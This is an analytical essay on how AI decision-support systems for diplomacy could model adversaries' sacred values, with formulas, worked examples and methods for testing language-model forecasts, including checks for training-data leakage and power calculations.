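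### Knowing about a taboo and acting on it

There is a good case that current models would do better than these studies suggest. By December 2026, every model tested in them has a much stronger successor. The main research on sacred values appeared in prominent journals, so models have very probably learned from it, and a current one should be able to explain the backfire effect when asked. In Jensen and colleagues' follow-up test, a quarter of the answers advising China mentioned its no-first-use policy on nuclear weapons, which suggests that models also bring in knowledge of a particular state without being told to.

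The taboo study gives a reason for caution, because its models often recognized a taboo when asked about it directly but failed to respect it when asked for help. In China, for example, a green hat implies that a man's wife is unfaithful. The researchers asked directly whether one can give a Chinese man a green hat, and separately asked for help in situations that involved the taboo without mentioning it. Across 12 models and three languages, between 63 and 92 percent of the answers to these requests for help ignored or endorsed the offense. In English, GPT-4o-mini recognized about 95 percent of the taboos when asked directly, but failed to respect roughly seven in ten of those when asked for help.

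An analyst could run into the same gap by asking a model how large a payment would persuade Iran to give up enrichment, on the assumption that some payment would. Even a model that can describe the research might answer with a figure instead of warning that the offer could backfire. This is an analogy rather than a finding, because most of the taboos in the study concern customs and etiquette, and breaking one by accident is different from misjudging what someone would die for.

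It is unclear whether stronger models will close the gap on their own. Versions of Qwen3 that reasoned before answering did slightly better than those that did not, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the most capable models in the study, gave offensive answers to 87 percent of the hidden-taboo questions in English. Targeted training worked much better, raising the share of taboos that Qwen3-14B both recognized and respected in English from 29 to 84 percent. This suggests that the failure comes from training and is not a permanent limit of language models.

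## Ways to represent such motives in decision support

When a language model recommends a payment, its user cannot easily see what the recommendation assumes about the opponent's motive. Designers of a decision-support system (software that sets out an official's options and the likely result of each) can make that assumption explicit in at least four ways. They can give the stake a very large weight, give it strict priority over everything else, represent the offer itself as changing how the opponent sees the deal, or assign a probability that the opponent holds the stake sacred.

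### A very large weight

The easiest change is to keep the ordinary model and enter a bigger number. Suppose a government can have a payment of m if it accepts a deal that carries a chance q of losing the stake. It accepts if

m > q × w

where w is the weight it puts on the stake. If the deal gives the stake up outright, q is 1. With a weight of 50 for an ordinary stake and 5,000 for a sacred one, a payment of 100 would buy the first and not the second. Economists use similar sums for everyday moral choices. In a model by Levitt and List that *Mathematical foundations of moral preferences* (2021) describes, the value of an action is the money it brings plus a moral cost or benefit.

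With a large weight, the model predicts that the government will refuse any realistic sum but accept a very small risk to the sacred stake. At a risk of one in a million, the stake counts for only 0.005. This prediction fits the experiments in which people accepted tiny risks to things they had called untouchable.

The formula cannot produce the backfire effect, because each extra unit of money makes the deal one unit better, however large w is. It assumes that payments and values influence a decision independently of each other, which Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012) call separability. They cite Levitt and List's work as an example of this assumption, and their survey of fifty experiments, *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, presents evidence that it often fails.

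### Strict priority

A dictionary orders words by their first letter and looks at the second only when the first letters match. A lexicographic preference works the same way. Let s be how much of the sacred thing a deal preserves, and m the money it brings. The government prefers deal A to deal B if

s(A) > s(B), or s(A) = s(B) and m(A) > m(B)

Under this rule, a government won't give up something sacred, such as a shrine, for any sum. The rule also predicts that it will bargain hard over everything else, which may include oil and prisoners, because it chooses the most valuable deal that leaves the sacred thing intact.

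The rule fails when the threat to the sacred thing is small. A one-in-a-million risk lowers s slightly, and under the rule no amount of money can make up for it, which contradicts the results for tiny risks in the same experiments. A designer can fix this by ruling out only deals whose risk to the sacred thing exceeds some limit, but then someone has to estimate the limit. The rule also needs a ranking when two sacred values conflict. If recognition ranks above land, the rule predicts that the government would give up the land for recognition at once, but real absolutists only became less hostile.

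Giving the sacred value strict priority over money also fails to capture the backfire effect. When two deals give up the same sacred thing, this rule ranks the one with more money higher, but absolutists in the surveys reacted worse to the deal that included money.

*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026), which models how people choose when their priorities conflict, warns that attaching such a rule to a person's responses, and not to their underlying commitments, assumes that the refusal is only behavior. The difference could matter after a war. A government that merely cannot sign away a province and one that is committed to it would both refuse the same offer today, but the first may learn to live without the province, while the second will keep trying to get it back.

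### A utility that depends on the offer

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes present a model in which a payment changes the motive it is meant to reinforce. They introduce it with a story from the economist Thomas Schelling, who worked at the White House in the early 1950s. Schelling recalled that Friday meetings often resumed on Saturday mornings and nobody objected. After the president ordered overtime pay for Saturday work, Saturday meetings "virtually disappeared".

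Their model concerns people who already want to do what the payment encourages, so applying it to peace deals is an extension. For an opponent who must give up a stake worth V in return for a payment m, it could look like this:

U = m − V − K − k × m

Here K is the fixed offense that any payment causes, and k is the added offense per unit of money. With no payment, K does not apply and U is −V. The opponent accepts if U is above zero.

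Suppose V is 50, K is 30 and k is 0. A deal with no payment is worth −50, and adding a payment of 20 lowers that to −60. Payments above 30 make the deal better than one with no payment, and payments above 80 secure acceptance. If k is 1.2 instead, the deal is worth −84 with a payment of 20 and −120 with a payment of 200, and every increase in the payment makes the deal worse.

Laboratory studies have found both kinds of effect. In one that Bowles and Polanía-Reyes describe, people were less willing to help a stranger load a sofa into a van for a small payment than for nothing, but more willing for a moderate one. K produces this pattern. In a game with 192 German students, each unit of bonus raised contributions to a common pool by about a quarter less than self-interest alone would predict, which suggests that k is above zero but well below 1.

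In the original formula, both penalties grow with the strength of a person's values. The same payment therefore offends a committed person more than an indifferent one, as it did in the peace-deal surveys. Sanctions can backfire or change behavior more than their size would predict. When Boston's fire department limited paid sick leave in 2001, firefighters' sick days roughly doubled within two years. But in an experiment, a small fine made Colombian villagers more careful with a shared resource than its cost could explain. A designer should therefore allow K to be negative.

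The formula is weak because almost nobody knows K or k for a real opponent. Atran writes that disgust rose with the size of the payment, which would suggest a k above 1. The peace-deal experiments cannot separate K from k, because that would require testing at least two sums. Researchers should also test more than one formula. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) compared 526 formulas for how people value their own and others' payoffs, and none of the standard ones ranked in the top tier.

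An offer can also insult by being too small. *Over My Dead Body* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2009) models two partners who know which of them is weaker but may not remember this accurately later. Accepting a small share would leave the weaker partner with lasting proof of his inferiority, so he may make the same demands as the stronger one.

Suppose a partnership produces 90, and the strong partner could get 60 alone and the weak partner 20. If only income matters, any share between 20 and 30 satisfies the weak partner and leaves the strong one at least 60. If self-image matters half as much as income, and the partners later remember only the deal itself, the weak partner needs about 27. Once self-image matters more than income, he needs more than 30, so no deal is possible even though both partners know all the facts. A larger offer can remedy this kind of offense, so an analyst who mistakes wounded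 pride for a sacred value will advise against a payment that might have worked.

### A mixture of types

An analyst rarely knows whether a stake is sacred to a particular opponent. A mixture model makes that uncertainty part of the forecast. Let P be the probability that this opponent treats this stake as sacred. The chance of refusal is

P × (refusal rate if sacred) + (1 − P) × (refusal rate if ordinary)

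Suppose P starts at 10 percent, and under heavy pressure an opponent refuses 95 percent of the time if the stake is sacred and 20 percent if it is ordinary. The forecast is 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.20, or about 28 percent. If the opponent then refuses, Bayes' rule gives the new value of P:

0.095 / (0.095 + 0.18) ≈ 0.35

Further refusals raise it quickly.

| Refusals so far | Probability that the stake is sacred | Forecast chance of another refusal |
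|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 28% |
| 1 | 35% | 46% |
| 2 | 71% | 74% |
| 3 | 92% | 89% |

These figures assume that refusals are independent once the type is known, which is often false. An ordinary government that refuses in March because it expects its enemy to tire will probably refuse in April for the same reason. If an ordinary government that has refused once has a 70 percent chance of refusing each later demand, three refusals raise P only to 49 percent. Three refusals in one war may therefore be little more evidence than one.

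The mixture alone does not produce the backfire effect either, because that depends on how the sacred type responds to money. A designer can combine it with the offer-dependent formula, so that a payment makes the ordinary type more willing and the sacred type less so. The combined model also explains why the same $40 billion could anger a minority of Iranians and leave the rest unmoved.

Bluffing weakens the inference. A government that would give up the stake for a good enough offer has a reason to call it sacred, since the other side may then improve its terms. If bluffing raises the ordinary type's refusal rate from 20 to 60 percent, three independent refusals increase P from 10 to only 31 percent. The verbal claim is even weaker evidence, because a government gives up almost nothing by making it.

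A leader who falsely claims that land is holy can also become bound by the claim. Dutta (2023), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, builds on Schelling's idea that a bargainer can hold to a demand because conceding would harm him. By making the claim to crowds, the leader ensures that he would lose more by giving up the land. An analyst who labels him a believer will correctly forecast his refusal but may misjudge what would end it. He might agree to concede quietly if he could deny it, while a sincere believer would still consider that a betrayal.

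### From individuals to states

None of the four formulas specifies whose motive it represents. A system needs at least three separate entries for a state or an armed movement.

| Group | What to record | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Who can approve or block a deal, and what each holds sacred | Whether the government signs |
| Committed minority | Its size, weapons and influence over leaders | Whether a signed deal survives |
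| Wider public | Support for the cause, recorded separately from support for the leaders | How long the government can hold out, and what signing would cost it |

If leaders have a 0.7 chance of signing and an armed minority has a 0.4 chance of wrecking a signed deal, the chance of a lasting deal is 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.42. With a single entry for the whole country, analysts couldn't see which of the two obstacles a new offer might remove.

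The public's entry needs care because people can reject a movement's leaders but keep its aims. In the 2025 Gaza survey that Atran describes, support for Hamas's leadership had declined, but most respondents remained committed to national sovereignty, Islamic law and the right of return. Most also favored outcomes short of eliminating Israel. An analyst with only Hamas's approval rating would have missed both these commitments and the outcomes people favored.

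A small minority can also bring others with it. In the sociologist Mark Granovetter's threshold model, each person joins an action once enough others have joined. Suppose 100 commanders are deciding whether to reject a ceasefire, and ten will reject it whatever happens. Of the other 90, one will reject it once 10 others have, another once 11 have, and so on up to 99. The first ten rejections prompt an eleventh, which prompts a twelfth, until all 100 have rejected it. If the tenth commander is ready to accept the ceasefire, only nine reject it, because nobody else will join with fewer than ten.

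A survey of the commanders' private views would look almost the same in both cases. Since nobody can measure thresholds that precisely, a system should run the model many times with different plausible thresholds and report how often the minority prevails. (A minority that controls the prisons and the guns may not need to persuade anyone.)

Similarly, Fershtman, Gneezy and Hoffman propose in *Taboos* that a taboo is stronger when more people obey it without considering a violation. A taboo that looks fixed in one year's survey could therefore weaken once enough people start to discuss breaking it.

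### Where the inputs come from

Surveys give the most direct evidence about the public. Atran's team first asks whether people would give up a value for money. In some studies, the team also asks whether they would do so for social rewards or under pressure from family and peers. Some experiments offer real cash. In one, participants could earn it by anonymously writing "I don't believe in God" on a piece of paper and burning it.

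*The price of your soul* reports another experiment, in which people could name a price between $1 and $100 for signing away a stated choice, or opt out. Most either asked for $1 or refused to sell. The researchers concede that $100 may have been too little for some people, though few bids came near the limit. Real money makes survey answers harder to fake, but signing a document doesn't commit anyone to act on it. Surveys in a police state can also mislead because people give the safe answer, and researchers can't run this kind of auction with a national security council.

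Leaders' speeches and writings are evidence about the people who make the decisions, and a language model can sort thousands of them by topic and date. They are also the easiest kind of evidence to bluff with. A leader who starts calling a program holy a month before talks may be preparing to bargain, or he may be making it harder for himself to retreat. Comparing what he tells his own officials with what he tells foreigners would help to distinguish these aims, when an agency can get both sets of statements.

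The mixture model relies most heavily on past refusals, which an analyst can easily misread. A record containing only "Iran refused" omits whether the offer was generous, whether Tehran had reason to believe it, and whether compliance would have made an attack less likely. The system should store the terms alongside the answer. It should also store acceptances, or its estimates for every opponent will drift toward the sacred type. After three independent refusals in the example, one acceptance under the same heavy pressure would cut P from 92 to 43 percent.

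Regional experts can supply a starting value for P and explain what a gesture would mean locally. They may also fit every event to one favorite theory, a habit associated with poor forecasts in Tetlock's study. A designer can reduce that risk by asking several experts independently for a probability and for the evidence that would change it. Estimates from exiles and from officials with a policy to defend need particular caution because they may reflect the policy the source wants.

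### What the user should see

An official who sees only "89 percent chance of refusal" cannot tell that the figure depends on a guess about motive. The display should name the person or group, the stake, the probability that they hold it sacred and the date of that estimate. It should show the evidence alongside, labeling each item as a survey, a speech, a past refusal or an expert's opinion. It should also give the forecast for each type of adversary separately, as well as for the mixture of types.

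The table shows such a display for a hypothetical opponent under heavy pressure. All the percentages are chances of refusal, and the rates for each type are invented.

| Offer added to the pressure | If sacred | If ordinary | Forecast at P = 10% | Forecast at P = 92% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95% | 20% | 28% | 89% |
| A payment | 98% | 10% | 19% | 91% |
| An apology | 80% | 20% | 26% | 75% |
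| An apology, with the payment as compensation | 70% | 10% | 16% | 65% |

A payment alone helps if the stake is probably ordinary and does slight harm if it is probably sacred. With these numbers, the switch between help and harm comes at a P of about 77 percent, and the display should show that figure. If the analysts' estimates of P range from 20 to 60 percent, their disagreement doesn't affect whether to offer money. A range of 60 to 90 percent includes the threshold, so the official has a reason to ask for more evidence first.

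When a language model supplies part of the forecast, the user also needs to know what trade-offs it makes. In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked models what a speaker would say to someone whose cake deserved, for example, one star out of five. From the answers, they estimated how much weight each model gave to being informative, being kind, and appearing to balance the two. The weights shifted predictably when a prompt told the model to favor one goal.

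A designer could try the same approach with a model that plays an adversary, varying money, recognition and territory instead of praise for cakes. Nobody seems to have done this yet. The formula would also need to change, because Murthy and colleagues add up weighted goals, and a simple sum cannot represent a payment that makes things worse.

### Stereotypes and diplomacy

The most serious objection to representing such motives is that a label such as "sacred" can stereotype a people and close off diplomacy. An official who reads that "Iranians hold the nuclear program sacred" may conclude that talks are pointless, although only a small minority of the Iranians surveyed in 2010 saw it that way. Governments also apply the label more readily to enemies than to themselves.

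The system should label a named group's attitude to a particular stake, never a nation or a faith. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, a review of research on status and identity, distinguishes sacred values from both religion and ideology and does not generalize findings about them to all believers. The system should also never set the probability P to 0 or 100 percent, because under Bayes' rule no new evidence could then change it.

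The other reply is that the label can add options. A model that contains only threats and payments has no row for an apology, so officials who use it won't see that option. In Atran's interviews with Hamas leaders, Mousa Abu Marzouk, then the movement's deputy chairman, rejected a deal without a right of return and became angry when the interviewers added American aid. "We do not sell ourselves for any amount," he said. When they proposed an Israeli apology for 1948 instead, he called it important "as a beginning", though not enough. Other Hamas leaders indicated that compensation could be part of a settlement if it came with an apology and the return of a token number of refugees. In the formula above, the apology lowers K, the offense that the money causes.

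The same exercise applies to the analyst's own side. Benjamin Netanyahu told the interviewers that he could accept Palestinian recognition if it was sincere and Palestinians changed their textbooks. A system that records only the enemy's sacred values will not show which concessions its own government would find unbearable.

Stephen Walt, a political scientist at Harvard, draws the opposite lesson. According to Atran, Walt thinks moral framing makes peace harder because critics will attack any compromise as a betrayal of those values, so negotiators should bargain over territory, resources and power instead. That is good advice if the stake is ordinary or if both sides can leave the sacred question unresolved, but it fails if one side regards the bargaining itself as an insult.

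Listing an apology as an option also rewards bluffing, since an opponent who learns that calling something sacred wins concessions will do it more often. Atran accepts that leaders on both sides may have been posturing. Before apologizing in public, a government could limit this risk by asking through an intermediary what the other side would do in return.

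## How to test whether the representation helps

A decision-support system can represent sacred values and still forecast no better than one that ignores them. To check whether the representation helps, a tester has to run the same system with and without it and compare both sets of forecasts with what people do. Survey experiments can produce results in weeks, while live crises may take years, so it makes sense to start with experiments and use live crises to test only the systems that pass.

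### Predicting new experiments

If a tester asks a language model how Israeli settlers reacted to a peace deal that included money, the model may reproduce the published answer from its training data, since that answer has been in print since 2007.

*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) tested models on a vaccination trial in Sweden. It held back part of the trial's data and asked the models how much a payment had raised vaccination. The increase in the held-back data was 4.7 percentage points. GPT-4o predicted 4.2, but that is the figure in the published study, so it may have recalled the result. Four models that the researchers had fine-tuned without data from the trial predicted 45, 20, 8 and −5 points.

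Models have done better on other experiments. In *AI Forecasting*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate Americans' answers in 70 survey experiments. The predicted and actual effects correlated at 0.85, and accuracy stayed high for unpublished studies. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) reached 78 percent accuracy on 276 field experiments, but found it harder to predict experiments on ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas, which raise issues similar to those raised by sacred values.

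The study closest to this subject is *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which had GPT-4o play the participants in three foreign-policy experiments. One of them tested whether people think less of a proposal when an adversary makes it. In groups, the simulated and human effects had the same direction in five of six comparisons. The exception came from the experiment on adversaries' proposals, where the human effect was not statistically significant. The human results dated from 2022, so reports of them may have been in GPT-4o's training data.

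A test should check whether the model predicts how effects differ between people, as well as the average effect, because the backfire effect appears only among absolutists. Zhu and colleagues checked 108 ways an effect might depend on a respondent's traits. People showed six such differences, but the model reproduced none of them and produced eleven that people did not show. About five of the 108 tests would look significant by chance, so this is weak evidence against the model, but it gives no reason to trust a model to predict who will react badly.

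A new experiment should therefore measure who holds the stake sacred, and the tester should record the system's predictions before anyone collects the answers. To detect a rise in anger as large as the one in the 2010 Iranian survey, about 0.4 standard deviations, researchers would need about 100 absolutists for each version of the deal. If 14 percent of respondents are absolutists, that means about 700 people per version. Including two payment amounts would also show whether anger grows with the sum. The representation of motive helps here only if the system predicts the results better with it than without it.

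### Scenarios that differ in one detail

The next test uses pairs of scenarios that are identical except for the motive. In one version, a government must give up a hill with a radar station. In the other, the hill also holds the tomb of the nation's founder. In another pair, the stake stays the same, but a mediator presents a sum of money either as compensation for past wrongs or as the price of the hill.

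Getting the direction right is the easier part. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, tested 24 models on a computer strategy game. They stopped eight games at turn 60 and played each one forward 1,000 times, which gave them close estimates of the true probabilities. The models made forecasts, learned one fact about what happened next, and forecast again. When the fact should have changed a forecast by more than five percentage points, the models moved the right way 86 to 94 percent of the time. But they misjudged the size of the change so often that, on average, their new forecasts were no more accurate than their old ones. (The researchers used the lowest reasoning setting where they could, so the models may be capable of more.)

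Testers should therefore compare the size of each predicted change with the change in responses from people who read the same scenarios. If people refuse the price 10 percentage points more often than the compensation, a system that predicts a 60-point difference gets the direction right but makes them look far more fanatical than they are. Some pairs of scenarios should differ only in a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the name of the country. If the name changes the forecast as much as the tomb does, the system is probably relying on a stereotype.

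A simulation could easily generate thousands of such pairs, with some governments programmed to reject money, but the correct answers would come from the programmer's theory of sacred values. Passing would show only that a system applies that theory consistently, which it could do even if real governments behave differently.

### Replaying past crises

In a replay, the system receives only the information available on a past date and forecasts what will happen next. For example, it might receive reports up to 20 February 2022 and forecast whether Kyiv will fall within a month. But if the model was trained in 2025, its training data includes many accounts of how Kyiv held out, a problem researchers call leakage.

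Telling the model to ignore later events does not solve the problem. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models forecasting questions and told them to use only what was known before January 2023. The models still did better on questions whose answers they could have seen in training. The instruction removed 48 percent of this advantage overall, but only 33 percent in politics and geopolitics. On one set of questions from late 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2 had a Brier score of 0.136 and GPT-5.1 had 0.204 (lower is better). DeepSeek-V3.2's training data probably covered the outcomes, while GPT-5.1's ended earlier. On questions new to both, their scores were similar.

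The models' written reasoning rarely mentioned later events, so reading it would not have exposed the leakage. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) proposes splitting the reasoning into claims and keeping only those that a program can date to before the cutoff. This should catch explicit references to later events, but it may miss knowledge that affects a forecast without appearing in the text.

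Even a faint memory of the outcome can distort a score. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model a leaked forecast as a blend:

forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome

Here the outcome is 1 or 0, and w is how far memory moves the forecast toward it. Suppose a forecaster who doesn't know the outcome gives Kyiv a 0.8 chance of falling. Kyiv holds, so the Brier score is 0.64. If w is 0.5, the forecast drops to 0.4 and the score to 0.16, which removes three-quarters of the error. Had the original forecast been 0.1, the score would have improved by less than 0.01. Leakage therefore inflates a model's apparent accuracy most on outcomes that surprised people, and the famous failures to predict the will to fight all involved such outcomes.

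A common check for leakage compares a model's scores before and after the end of its training data. Zhang and Stadie applied it to five leading models, using only questions whose answers could not have been in any of the models' training data. Four still failed the check, apparently because models have more information about periods close to the end of their training.

Leakage also affects a comparison of the same system with and without motive labels. If w is 0.5 in both runs, both scores shrink to a quarter of what they would be without leakage, and so does any real benefit from the labels. A label such as "holds Karbala sacred" might also help the model recognize the crisis, which would raise w and create a false benefit.

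One remedy is to use a model trained only on text from before the crisis. He, Lv and colleagues (2025) built a family of such models in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists others, including yearly versions from 1999 to 2024 and a group with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. The model in *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) could be used to forecast the crisis of July 1914, since it was not trained on text about the war. But it has only about 7 billion parameters, so a poor forecast might show only that the model is weak.

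Another remedy is to disguise the crisis. In *SocietyBench*, Wang, Bian and colleagues (2026) replaced the names in five real events, including a conflict between the United States and Iran, and shifted the dates by up to 180 days. They then had other models try to identify the events and revised the disguise when one succeeded. Restoring the real names and dates raised the tested models' scores for probability forecasts by only one point out of 100, so memory of the events seems to have helped little. The method is less suitable for sacred values, because renaming Jerusalem "Northport" also prevents the model from using what it knows about Jerusalem.

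The choice of crises can also introduce hindsight, a problem that *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes for forecasting questions in general. A tester should include every ultimatum in a given period, not only the famous ones. The experts who label the motives also know how each crisis ended, so they should work from documents of the time with the identifying details disguised.

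### Live forecasts with labels fixed in advance

A live test uses events that haven't happened yet, so knowledge of the outcome can't influence the experts or the system. Several independent experts estimate the probability that a named group holds a particular stake sacred, and they lock in their estimates before the system makes a forecast. The system then forecasts each case with and without those estimates. A third run should replace them with an equally long expert note on something else, since any extra information might improve the forecast.

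The tester should withhold market prices from the system, or at least score it against them. If traders have already allowed for an adversary's devotion, a system that copies their price gains nothing from the label. Some questions should ask whether the opponent will accept terms, and others whether it will still be refusing on a given date, because a model that habitually answers "no" to "will they surrender?" can seem to understand devotion. In SocietyBench, models were much better at rejecting events that did not happen than at confirming those that did.

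The score must count both failures to detect devotion and false predictions of fanaticism. For example, experts might label 20 cases sacred, yet the opponent concedes in eight of them (40 percent).

| Version of the system | Forecast chance of concession | Brier score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | 70% | 0.33 | Missed devotion |
| Treats the label as certain | 5% | 0.36 | False alarm of fanaticism |
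| Allows for mistaken labels | 45% | 0.24 | Small |

Testers should report these cases separately, grouping them by the labels that experts assigned in advance and never by the outcome. If testers looked only at governments that refused, a system that always predicted refusal would get a perfect score.

### How many cases it takes

Suppose a system gives every case labeled sacred a 50 percent chance of concession, but the true rate is 30 percent. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the error with a two-sided test at the usual 5 percent level, the number of cases needed is

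(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.3 × 0.7))² / (0.5 − 0.3)² ≈ 47

No single adversary provides 47 independent cases. Even the 33 air campaigns Pape studied are too few, and RAND's forecast for Iran adds only one case. If one dispute in ten involves a sacred stake, a tester would have to follow about 470 disputes to find 47 that do.

Repeated refusals in one war provide less evidence than refusals in separate wars. If each war produces five demands and the answers within a war correlate at 0.5, the tester needs three times as many demands as if the answers were independent, or 141 demands from about 28 wars.

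Showing that labels improve a system can take even more cases. In the earlier example of 100 governments under pressure, imperfect labels reduced the expected Brier score from 0.199 to 0.184. By a rough calculation, detecting that gain with the same power would take about 490 independent cases, and detecting the gain from perfect labels would still take about 90.

Testers can get more cases by combining data on many adversaries and by including smaller decisions, such as whether a delegation will attend talks after an insult. Such decisions are more common than surrenders, but a system that forecasts them well may still forecast surrenders poorly. Most of the early evidence will therefore have to come from experiments and paired scenarios.

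### How well AI systems forecast in 2026

By the summer of 2026, the best AI systems were about as accurate as the best human forecasters on broad sets of questions. ForecastBench compares them with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Several systems were statistically indistinguishable from this group in July, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. One, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets and similar platforms.

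The forecasting site Metaculus found much the same. Its professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, but by only 0.26 points in summer 2026 (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The 2026 gap is small enough that it could easily be due to chance.

The ForecastBench comparison has weaknesses. The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024. Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, objects in *Not So Fast* that they worked largely alone, without the discussion and updating they normally rely on. Entrants also see market prices. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that 442 of 527 entries did worse on market questions than the price they had been shown, and that none had demonstrably beaten it after correcting for the number of entries tested. The superforecasters' market score is based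 on only 57 questions.

These results are weak evidence about devoted adversaries, because the overall scores combine armed conflict with share prices and sports. Of the five events in SocietyBench, the disguised conflict between the United States and Iran had the lowest average score for probability forecasts. Six models scored between 55.0 and 68.9 out of 100 on it, while answering 50 percent to every question would earn 50. One conflict can't show that geopolitics is harder to forecast in general, but it is a reason not to assume that parity on ForecastBench extends to war.

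No public benchmark seems to isolate sacred values, honor or martyrdom in an adversary. *GYROval* (2026) comes closest, with a scale from sacred to secular values, but it measures models' own answers to 225 items in English and Russian and has no human sample. The taboo benchmark by He and colleagues also tests models' own behavior. A model could do well on both and still wrongly predict that Tehran would accept money to give up something it holds sacred.

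### A trial with analysts

A system that forecasts well may still not help the people who use it. To find out, a tester could give analysts a series of cases and randomly choose which ones include the motive display. Each analyst would give a probability and a confidence rating before and after seeing the system's output. Comparing cases with and without the display would separate its effect from that of having any software at all.

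The display can make analysts more confident but less accurate. Suppose opponents refuse in 70 percent of cases, and analysts without the display put the chance of refusal at 70 percent each time. Their average Brier score is 0.21. If the display persuades them to say 90 percent and opponents refuse just as often, the score worsens to 0.25, although the analysts may feel they understand the enemy better.

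Some practice cases should display a wrong label. Analysts who follow wrong labels as readily as right ones are not checking the evidence. The tester also shouldn't assume that a meeting will catch the mistake, because in the human experiments that Zhu and colleagues used, neither discussion among equals nor consultation with advisers significantly reduced participants' biases.

A live crisis provides only one outcome to score analysts against, however many take part. The new survey experiments would be more useful because each one provides measured responses to several offers. De Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, argues in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that people making decisions need to know why something is likely and what would change it, as well as how likely it is. The tester could therefore bring the test closer to an analyst's job by asking analysts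 which offer they would recommend. The display has improved their judgment if analysts who have it are more likely than the others to choose the offer that angered absolutists least, but not if they are only more confident in their choices.
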